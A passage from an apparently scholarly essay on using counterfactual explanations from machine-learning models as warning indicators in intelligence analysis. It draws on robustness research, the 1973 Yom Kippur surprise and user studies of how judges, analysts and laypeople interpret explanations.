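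The failure rate can vary even for the same test, model and method. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, repeated the credit test with logistic regression and Wachter's method, and about 46% of the counterfactuals failed, compared with 4% in the table, presumably because the two teams prepared the data or set up the search differently. An agency would have to measure the failure rate for its own model.

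Some counterfactuals fail when a model is retrained, even on the same data. In *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change*, Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango (2024) retrained neural networks and changed only the random numbers that training starts from. On a set of home-loan records, a quarter of the counterfactuals from an ordinary search no longer produced the intended decision.

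### Testing a counterfactual on 32 models

Stępka and colleagues' remedy, BetaRCE, moves a counterfactual until most retrained models agree on it:

1. The user decides which changes to guard against, such as new random numbers or a new sample of the data.
2. The program retrains the model 32 times with changes of that kind and keeps all the versions.
3. It runs an ordinary counterfactual through all 32 and counts how many give the desired output.
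4. It turns the count into a cautious estimate of the share of *all* such models that would agree. If 32 of 32 agree, the share is at least 94% or so, with 95% confidence. If one disagrees, the figure drops to about 88%.
5. If the estimate is below the user's target, say 90%, the program tries random points in a ring around the counterfactual and widens the ring until a point passes.

The extra distance depends on what the user guards against. On the home-loan records, the ordinary counterfactuals were 2.78 from the original on average. Guarding against new random numbers raised the share of counterfactuals that remained valid from 75% to 90% and the distance to 2.91. Guarding against a new sample of data raised the share from 79% to 88%, just short of the target, and the distance to 4.50. The second case is closer to an agency's situation, because next quarter's data will differ from this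 quarter's. The estimate covers only the changes the user thought of. When the models changed in some other way, the share that remained valid sometimes fell by a further 4 percentage points.

For State A, a counterfactual that works on both versions of the model needs four brigades to leave instead of two, which doubles the distance. Refitting a model with four inputs 32 times takes seconds. Nobody can do that with a large language model, so an agency that uses one can test its indicators only on the versions the developer releases.

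Upadhyay and colleagues' program, ROAR, repeatedly finds the small change in the model's weights that would do the most damage to the current counterfactual, then moves the counterfactual to withstand it, all without retraining the model. For logistic regression on small-business loans from different years, this raised the share of counterfactuals that remained valid from 31% to 98%, with no increase in average distance. On the corrected credit records, the share rose from 54% to 94%, but the average distance tripled. ROAR did worse in later tests. Stępka and colleagues found that only about 41% of its counterfactuals on diabetes data remained valid, fewer than with ordinary methods, even after they had searched for good settings. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) reports that for a neural network, ROAR's average change could exceed the distance between the two most dissimilar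 people in the data.

Newer methods do better, but they can't avoid the cost. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, describe the set of nearly optimal models as an ellipsoid around the best one, which gives a formula for the worst score that any of them would assign:

worst score = ordinary score − penalty

The penalty is larger for unusual inputs, for which there is little training data. Turbal and colleagues prove that requiring a counterfactual to hold across a wider set of models always increases its distance from the original input. With neural networks on one credit dataset, all of their counterfactuals remained valid after retraining, compared with 83% of those from a rival method, but theirs were 13% farther from the original inputs.

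*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) shows that it can be harder to find a change that flips many models than one that flips a single model. In a test with 24 linear models of German credit risk, a change within a distance limit of 2 could flip a given model in 92.5% of cases on average, but one change could flip all 24 in only 57%. Raising the limit to 5 almost closed the gap. Jabbari also searched for the smallest change that would flip all 12 neural networks in a set, then tried it on 50 new ones. It flipped all 50 in 0% to 2% of cases, depending on the dataset. Requiring all 50 is strict, but the result suggests that checking an indicator against a dozen models gives little protection if the search stops at the smallest change that flips them all.

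Distance can make an indicator appear too late for warning. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, found across 39 datasets that robust counterfactuals move toward regions full of typical cases with the desired outcome. For State A, that means a complete stand-down, which would come too late to be a useful indicator.

Ganesh and colleagues would rather shift some of the burden to the model's owner. If an old counterfactual has a probability p of remaining valid under a randomly retrained model, the probability that it remains valid under at least one of k such models is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 50% and ten models, that is 99.9%. A lender can keep its promise to an applicant by choosing a model under which the counterfactual is still valid, though there may be no single model that suits every applicant. An intelligence agency has made no such promise to State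 A, and choosing a model because it reproduced last month's list would hide a real disagreement from readers. The agency would do better to rerun the list on every new version of the model and tell readers which entries have changed. A policymaker can benefit from such a correction, unlike a borrower who has already spent three months following the old advice.

### Israel before October 1973

Retraining a model on similar data is a mild change compared with an adversary adopting a new strategy. Before October 1973, Israeli military intelligence had an explicit condition for war, known as "the conception". The Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry, described it as the belief that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyze the Israeli air force at its main airfields, and that Syria would attack only together with Egypt. According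 to the Wilson Quarterly (2014), Israeli intelligence also assumed that Egypt was waiting for Scud missiles as a deterrent.

This looks like a good indicator because bombers and missiles are specific and hard to hide, and Israel had excellent sources. The International Institute for Counter-Terrorism's *The Mossad Did Its Part* describes hundreds of reports from 1972 and 1973, many based on original documents, on how Egypt and Syria were equipping their armies.

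Egypt and Syria attacked on October 6. The Agranat Commission concluded that the conception had by then "in practice become obsolete." Egypt's first objective was to advance only ten kilometers east of the Suez Canal. Its army could be protected there by its own anti-aircraft missiles, so it had much less need to destroy airfields deep inside Israel.

On the eve of the war, Israel's Egyptian informant Ashraf Marwan reported that Egypt's new medium-range missiles were not yet operational and would not be used in an attack, according to a document in the Israel State Archives. An analyst who was waiting for those missiles would have found this accurate report reassuring.

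Bayes' rule shows how much the reassurance had shrunk. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an Egyptian attack at 30% and then learns that Egypt still lacks the weapons (the probabilities here are invented):

| Egypt's strategy | Probability of no weapons if attack is coming | Probability of no weapons if not | New probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the weapons | 0.05 | 0.90 | 2% |
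| Attack without them | 0.80 | 0.90 | 28% |

A model trained on the years before 1973 would have had the same weakness. If Egypt had stayed at peace whenever it lacked bombers, the model might well have learned to treat bombers as necessary for an attack. "Egypt acquires long-range bombers" would have been a valid and plausible counterfactual. BetaRCE would probably have passed it too, because 32 models trained on the same history would tend to learn the same rule. Only a case in which Egypt attacked without the bombers could have corrected them, and the first such case was the 1973 war.

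Historians and former officials disagree about how much of the failure the conception explains. The International Institute for Counter-Terrorism argues that Mossad documents showed Egypt closing the gaps with long-range bombers and Scuds. If so, much of the condition had been met and analysts failed to act on it. This need not contradict Marwan, since missiles can arrive before their crews are ready to fire them. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune denies that the conception caused the initial failure. There were other warnings. The day before the attack, five of the six senior Israeli analysts working on Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but the leaders who relied on their agency didn't know that.

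The case therefore suggests that an indicator can stop being valid while every report about it remains accurate, though it is only weak evidence that a bad indicator caused the surprise. The analyst's best protection is to write down the assumption behind the indicator, here that Egypt must disable Israel's air force first, and to watch for signs that it has failed. Training for a shallow crossing under missile cover would have been such a sign. ODNI asks for indicators of this kind in standard 3, but a counterfactual search can't find them if the model has no input for how a war would be fought.

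### Crying wolf

A government may also create false alarms. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, called 1971 "the Year of Decision" but didn't attack, then made more threats in 1972. By 1973, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Military Intelligence*, Israeli intelligence had come to see these threats as empty. Egypt also held repeated exercises near the canal, so its final preparations could look like another exercise.

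Exercises like these leave a build-up visible but make it common in peacetime. Suppose the chance of an attack is 10%, and the chance of seeing a build-up is 95% if an attack is coming. If the chance of seeing one when no attack is coming is only 10%, a build-up raises the chance of an attack to 51%. If frequent exercises increase that 10% to 50%, the same build-up raises the chance of an attack to just 17%.

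Retraining can make this worse. Each exercise enters the data as another case of many brigades and no attack, so the next version of the model gives brigades less weight. Its counterfactuals will then require more brigades to arrive before the output changes to "attack".

Deception also works better when the people involved don't know about it. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War* reports, based on testimony to the Agranat Commission, that two days before the attack at least 93% of Egyptian officers did not know it was coming. Most officers a spy might have asked could therefore have denied it honestly.

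### The cheapest change to fake

State A may want to look peaceful. On the original scale, the nearest counterfactual is a fall of just over 0.7 in press hostility, which the government could arrange by calling a few editors. Such a change would be an adversarial example made by a real adversary. An analyst who searches for the smallest change that flips the model's output has done much of what a deceiver would do to find the easiest one, and if the indicator list leaked, State A would learn what to change.

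Most research on how people respond to counterfactuals concerns applicants who want a favorable decision, not governments hiding an attack. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* examines what happens when applicants follow explanations and the model then changes in response. The applicants may still be rejected, and the paper advises institutions against relying on standard counterfactual explanations. Recommendations that improve the real outcome remain valid under a broader range of conditions. State A does not want to improve the real outcome, so an agency should expect its indicators to become unreliable at least as quickly once State A knows them.

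*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) shows that a model's designer can also deceive, by training a neural network so that a small change in the input makes the search return a drastically different counterfactual. This worked against four common methods, including Wachter's and DiCE, though the designer generally had to know which method an auditor would use. State A couldn't do this from outside, but the risk matters to an agency that buys its model from a contractor. The agency could change the inputs slightly, repeat the search with several programs and check whether the counterfactuals change sharply. For linear models, Turbal and colleagues prove that their robust counterfactual never moves farther than the input does.

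Defenders of counterfactuals can reply that the search should prefer changes that are hard to fake. Some distance functions already account for how hard a feature is to change. The one that Turbal and colleagues suggest for mixed data can weight each categorical feature by this difficulty. Upadhyay and colleagues learned a cost function from comparisons of which of two features is harder to change. An agency could ask its analysts similar questions about State A, although Upadhyay and colleagues simulated the answers instead of asking people.

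The weights have to work in the opposite direction from a borrower's. A change that is hard for a borrower should count as far away, while one that is hard for State A to fake should count as near. The simplest way to do this is to divide each distance by the cost of faking the change, here on an invented scale from 1 to 10:

| Change | Distance | Cost of faking | Distance ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
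| Press hostility falls by just over 0.7 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Diplomats return | 1.00 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Two brigades go home | 0.67 | 8 | 0.08 |

The brigades move to the top of the list. They stay there as long as their score is above 2 and the other scores don't change, so rough scores are enough to rank them first. But their score of 8 assumes that they actually return to their barracks, and moving them out of the satellites' view would be much easier.

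A good indicator has to be easy for a peaceful government to produce as well as damaging for an attacker to fake. This is close to requiring an extreme likelihood ratio. Handing over all its tanks to foreign inspectors would be ruinous for a government planning an attack, but a peaceful government would hardly do it either, so an analyst could wait forever to see it. A deception may also be less of a burden than it appears. Egypt's exercises presumably helped to train the troops who later crossed the canal, so Egypt would have had reason to hold some of them anyway.

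Even with good weights, the search stops at the smallest version of a change that is hard to fake. If State A has eight brigades and needs only six to attack, it can send two home and still attack. Requiring four to leave, as in the test on both versions of the model, would remove half its force and make the deception much harder, but the analyst would have to wait longer for reassurance.

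## Do people draw the right conclusions from counterfactual explanations?

A reader can misunderstand "two brigades leave" and be misled by it, even if it changes the output of every version of the model and is too costly for State A to fake. In one experiment, experienced professionals first mistook counterfactuals for news, even though each is a single, seemingly simple sentence of the form "if this had been different." Once corrected, they saw no reason to use them.

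### Eight judges and a risk score

For *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), Yacoby, Green and colleagues interviewed eight sitting judges from two US states. All worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that scores defendants awaiting trial on nine facts, such as their age and past failures to appear in court. It gives one score for the risk that the defendant will miss a hearing and another for the risk of a new arrest. A chart then converts the scores into a recommendation, which the researchers labeled from A (least restrictive) to F (most restrictive).

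The judges read realistic invented cases, thought aloud and decided whether to release each defendant. They then saw two boxes of counterfactuals, one listing single changes to the defendant's record that would have made the recommendation more lenient and the other listing changes that would have made it stricter. The judges could then revise their decisions. They reviewed an average of 4.4 cases in about an hour.

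All eight judges mistook the counterfactuals for facts. When a counterfactual described a defendant with one missed hearing instead of two, one judge thought the record now showed only one. When a counterfactual added a pending charge, judges wanted to know what the charge was. The two boxes added to the confusion, because a real record couldn't have become both better and worse. One judge gave up, saying "I'm at an impasse."

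Yacoby and colleagues told the judges that nothing in the record had changed, and the judges then ignored the counterfactuals. The researchers added a live presentation for the last four judges on what counterfactuals mean and how to use them. Nearly all of these judges could explain counterfactuals correctly afterwards, but they responded to the actual cases much as the first four had.

Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is part of the reason. Judges often ask whether a victim would have come to harm if the defendant had acted more reasonably. That question is about a person's conduct, whereas a counterfactual about the defendant's record is about how the formula works. Only one judge saw a use for this information, and would question the formula if one small change moved the recommendation several steps. The same judge might use a counterfactual to decide what to ask about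 in court, such as the circumstances of an old missed hearing. An analyst who rechecks the brigade count because the model's output depends on it does much the same.

The sample was only eight judges, who saw one layout and decided no real cases. Still, readers of intelligence could easily make the first mistake. A busy policymaker who sees "two brigades leave: attack unlikely" might think that two brigades have left. An indicator list for State A would also include changes in both directions.

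The judges ignored counterfactuals because the events described hadn't happened. That reason applies less well to an intelligence judgment, because State A's brigades may still leave, whereas a defendant's record is fixed. A reader can fairly dismiss "if there had been six brigades on Tuesday" by saying it didn't happen, but that response doesn't work for "if two brigades leave this month." Readers might therefore be more willing to use a counterfactual rewritten as a future event, though the study didn't test this.

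### Numbers are harder than yes or no

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested how well explanations help people predict a model's output. Their 127 participants used a simulated app that predicts whether a drinker is over the legal limit for driving. Its inputs are the person's sex, weight and drinks, how long they drank, and whether their stomach was full.

Participants first predicted the app's answer for 40 drinkers and got feedback after each one. One group's feedback included a counterfactual, for example that 3 units instead of 4 would have kept John under the limit. Another group got a causal explanation ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and a third got only the answer. All three groups then predicted the answers for 40 new drinkers without feedback and rated their satisfaction and trust afterward.

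| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Answer only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People made only about two more correct predictions in every 40 with counterfactual explanations than with the answer alone. The difference in accuracy between counterfactual and causal explanations was not statistically significant, although people liked and trusted the counterfactuals much more. An agency would therefore learn little about which explanations helped its analysts by asking which ones they preferred.

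The type of input made a clearer difference. People did better when considering the drinker's sex or whether the stomach was full than when considering weight or drinking time. With practice they improved only on the two yes/no inputs. This was true whichever explanation they got, so counterfactuals didn't remove the difficulty with numerical inputs. Warren and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the number of possible values, since drinking time had 60 values in the study and sex had two.

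For State A, readers would probably understand "diplomats return" more easily than "press hostility falls by just over 0.7." An analyst could replace the index with a yes/no event, such as the main state newspaper going a week without threatening the neighbor, but would then need to check that this event still changes the model's output.

An explanation can also be clear and correct but answer the wrong question. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker* (2022) tested a counterfactual for temporal arteritis, an inflammation of arteries in the head. Participants were told that without scalp and jaw pain, the app would have suggested a migraine. This was medically valid, but they found it harder to understand than a similar explanation for migraine. The paper suggests that they may have been wondering about another condition, such as a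 stroke. In Lipton's terms, the explanation may have used a different foil from the one they had in mind. Similarly, a policymaker who fears that State A is bluffing learns little from a list of indicators that distinguish an attack from an exercise.

Few developers of counterfactual methods check for such problems. Warren and colleagues cite a review in which only 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations included any test with users. Delaney and colleagues reviewed the existing tests and found mixed evidence that the explanations are effective.

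### Rejecting wrong answers, and right ones

Analysts may also use counterfactuals to decide whether to trust the model. Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, studied this with seven therapists and ten people without medical experience. Participants watched videos of stroke patients lifting a hand to the mouth and rated the movement. They then saw an AI model's rating and could change their own.

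Each participant worked under two conditions. In one, the system showed the three features that mattered most to its rating, such as the range of elbow movement. In the other, it also showed counterfactuals from DiCE, the program that searches for a varied set of them. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was wrong in five of every eight.

Wrong ratings from the model made people perform worse than they had alone, but their performance fell less with counterfactuals. The therapists' F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, fell by 8.6 points with features only and by 2.8 with counterfactuals. The other participants' score fell by 18.0 and 14.0 points, respectively. Counterfactuals also brought trust closer to the model's actual accuracy. The model was right 37.5% of the time, and participants rated their trust in it at 74 out of 100 with features only and 45 with counterfactuals.

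Lee and Chew report that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance by 21%. That figure is the net gain in correct decisions, 29 out of 136, and it combines a benefit with a cost. This table separates them, using the number of right and wrong ratings that each group saw:

| Effect of adding counterfactuals | Therapists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong ratings accepted | 11 fewer, out of 35 | 28 fewer, out of 50 |
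| Right ratings rejected | 6 more, out of 21 | 4 more, out of 30 |

The people without experience became much better at telling right ratings from wrong ones. The therapists mostly became more skeptical, rejecting an extra 31% of the wrong ratings and an extra 29% of the right ones. That helps when a model is wrong most of the time. But if the same rates applied to a model that was right 90% of the time, the therapists would accept about 3 fewer wrong ratings and reject about 26 more right ones per 100. The rates would probably change, because people would come to trust a better model more, and seven therapists are too few for a precise estimate. Still, an agency can't assume that explanations that help analysts resist a bad model will also help them use a good one.

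Explanations seem to help when they make the AI's mistakes easy to see. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) includes a small exploratory study of such explanations, with 31 new participants. The more obvious the mistake, the less people over-relied on the AI. A counterfactual can make a mistake obvious when the error concerns something it mentions. For example, an analyst who learns that the judgment "attack" depends on 0.7 points of press hostility has a reason to doubt it. But a miscounted brigade would look the same in a counterfactual as a correctly counted one.

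*Fool Me Once?* (2024) describes a large study of clinicians in which written explanations led to severe over-reliance. Written explanations could help when combined with visual ones that highlighted parts of the image. Indicators that a language model writes for its own judgment may also cause over-reliance, since they will be well written whether or not they are correct.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes that when people's trust in the AI is high, they should be shown reasons why it might be wrong. It cites earlier studies in which such reasons reduced over-reliance. An indicator list could do something similar by putting the evidence against an attack beside the model's estimate.

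### Evidence for every hypothesis

Miller's proposal to replace recommendations with evidence for and against each option has also been tested. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether houses in Ames, Iowa, had sold for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the model's prediction and the evidence for and against it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the prediction. A third saw the evidence for and against each of the three price levels, also without the prediction.

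Participants judged 12 houses, and the model was wrong on half of them. Participants divided 100 points among the three prices, and the researchers calculated a Brier score from their answers. The score penalizes confident mistakes, so lower is better.

| What people saw | Brier score | Agreed with the model when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 0.29 | 82% | 74% |
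| Evidence for the prediction only | 0.30 | 59% | 54% |
| Evidence for all three prices | 0.27 | 76% | 53% |

People who saw the prediction went along with it only 8 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The gap was 23 points for people who saw evidence for every price. The improvement in the Brier score was small but statistically significant, and it took no extra time.

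In a second experiment, 95 other people explained their choices. Those who saw evidence for all three prices used it more, and some noticed when two prices had about equal support. But they still followed misleading evidence. For one house, all the evidence favored a medium price and everyone in that group chose it, although the correct answer was high.

This supports giving analysts separate evidence for an attack, an exercise and a bluff, as standard 4 encourages. It doesn't show that such evidence works better than counterfactuals, because Le and colleagues didn't include counterfactuals. The participants also weren't experts, and the model was wrong half the time, which again gives an advantage to whatever makes people trust it less.

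### Fraud analysts and their usual work

The study closest to an intelligence analyst's daily work looked at fraud review in online shopping. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) recruited three professional fraud analysts to review past transactions that were hard for a retailer's model to classify. As in their normal work, the analysts could approve a transaction, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

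The analysts first worked from the transaction data alone, then with the model's fraud score, and then with explanations of the score. They reviewed 500 transactions in each condition. The explanations came from three popular programs that list the inputs that most influenced a score. As a check, the researchers also showed the analysts explanations that listed random or irrelevant inputs, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

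| What analysts saw | Revenue lost to wrong decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| Explanation from TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds |
| Explanation from TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds |
| Explanation from LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds |
| Random inputs | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
| Irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

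The score made the analysts faster. Adding explanations slowed them down again without significantly improving their decisions, and the real explanations did no better than the random lists. But the analysts were sure of their decision more often with a real explanation (27% to 36% of the time) than with the score alone (24%). An explanation that raises an analyst's confidence without improving the decision could make the published confidence level less accurate.

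An earlier study with the same three analysts had found that explanations improved accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that half of the transactions in that study were fraudulent, compared with 15% in reality, and that it treated every mistake as equally costly. Similarly, a test of warning indicators would be a poor guide to real warning work if half the practice standoffs ended in war, or if a missed attack counted the same as a false alarm.

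The experiment had only three analysts, and the explanations always came last, so practice may have affected the times. The explanations also weren't counterfactuals. None of the experiments described here tested counterfactuals as indicators. To do that, researchers would have to give analysts a list of them, let events unfold and check whether the analysts changed their judgments at the right moments.

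### Grading a list against the directive

ODNI requires all analytic products to meet its standards, so somebody has to decide whether a machine-produced list is good enough. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman tested whether people can make such decisions consistently. They adapted the scale ODNI's evaluators use to rate reports from "poor" to "excellent" on most of the tradecraft standards. The raters were postgraduate students in London with experience of grading but not of intelligence work.

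In the first experiment, 41 students rated 27 reports on invented reasoning problems, with three raters for each report. In the second, 36 other students first practiced for about 45 minutes in groups of two or three, agreeing on ratings for a sample report. They then rated 13 of the original reports individually. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when ratings of the same report are hardly more alike than ratings of different reports. They also compared the ratings with those of experts who knew the problems well.

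| | Without practice | With practice |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among three raters | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.33 to 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.89 |
| Correlation with experts' ratings | 0.29 | 0.61 |

Practice seems to help, but the confidence intervals are very wide. The 13 reports had the lowest agreement in the first experiment, so agreement would probably have risen somewhat without practice. Students who practiced together also rated the same report, so they may have agreed more because they picked up one another's habits. The higher correlation with the experts suggests that they also learned something more useful.

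A single rater's scores were unreliable even after practice, and Marcoci and colleagues conclude that no analyst should assess a report alone. ODNI's office has two evaluators rate each product and discuss it, and a third checks the result. An agency would have little reason to rely on one reviewer, or one run of a language model, to judge whether a list of indicators met Directive 203.

Agreement improved on standards 2 (uncertainty) and 4 (alternatives), but did not clearly improve on standard 3, where counterfactuals fit best. Each standard is also graded as a whole, so a report could score well on alternatives even if its indicator for one of them was poor.

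Reviewers would probably agree more on narrower questions about each entry, such as whether a named source could observe the event within 30 days. They can run the model to check whether the event would change its output, so they don't need to rate that. Deciding whether the event *should* change the judgment is harder, and a high tradecraft score isn't enough to show that it should. Marcoci and colleagues didn't test whether better-rated reports made more accurate predictions.

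Indicators written by people deserve the same scrutiny. Marcoci and colleagues cite a review that found studies of only six of the 12 structured techniques in the CIA's primer. According to the review, only one technique had consistently worked in experiments.

### From the model to the world

A policymaker who reads the list may mistake a counterfactual about a model for one about the world, even if the reviewer does not. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, measured how readily people make this mistake. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system had used nine facts about Tom to predict a salary below £30,000. The third group also got a counterfactual for each fact. For example, the system would have predicted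 a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

People then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend each change. Those who had seen counterfactuals gave higher ratings than both other groups, even for changes that could hardly raise anyone's pay. The effect was fairly small, and it didn't appear for education or choice of sector, which people already considered good ways to earn more.

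The researchers then repeated the experiment with 271 people and gave half of them a note. For those who saw counterfactuals, the note said that AI systems learn correlations, which need not be causal, and that the explanations described these correlations. The note lowered their recommendations to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction. An agency could easily add such a note to a list for State A, which might discourage a mediator from pressing State A to reopen its embassy just to lower the model's estimate.

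Tešić and Hahn's note tells people not to confuse prediction with causation, but it doesn't tell them how well a fact predicts. That matters more for warning, because an indicator has to predict well. Participants rated how well each fact predicted salary. Merely learning that the AI used a fact raised those ratings, and the note made no significant difference to them. A reader may likewise overrate the press index simply because the model includes it.

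A list for State A could deal with both this and the judges' confusion by stating the current facts and separating the model's behavior from the analyst's expectation:

| What the model does | What the analyst expects |
|---|---|
| All eight brigades are still at the border. With six, and everything else unchanged, the model's estimate would be 49% instead of 64%. | If two brigades return to their home barracks, an attack becomes very unlikely (about 15%), because governments rarely send troops home before attacking. |
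| The press is as hostile as last week. If hostility fell by 0.75, the model's estimate would be 49%. | A quieter press would change little (about 58%), because a government planning an attack might also order it. |

None of these experiments tested this layout. An agency could test it with little effort by showing it to a few dozen policy staff and asking them an hour later whether any brigades have left.
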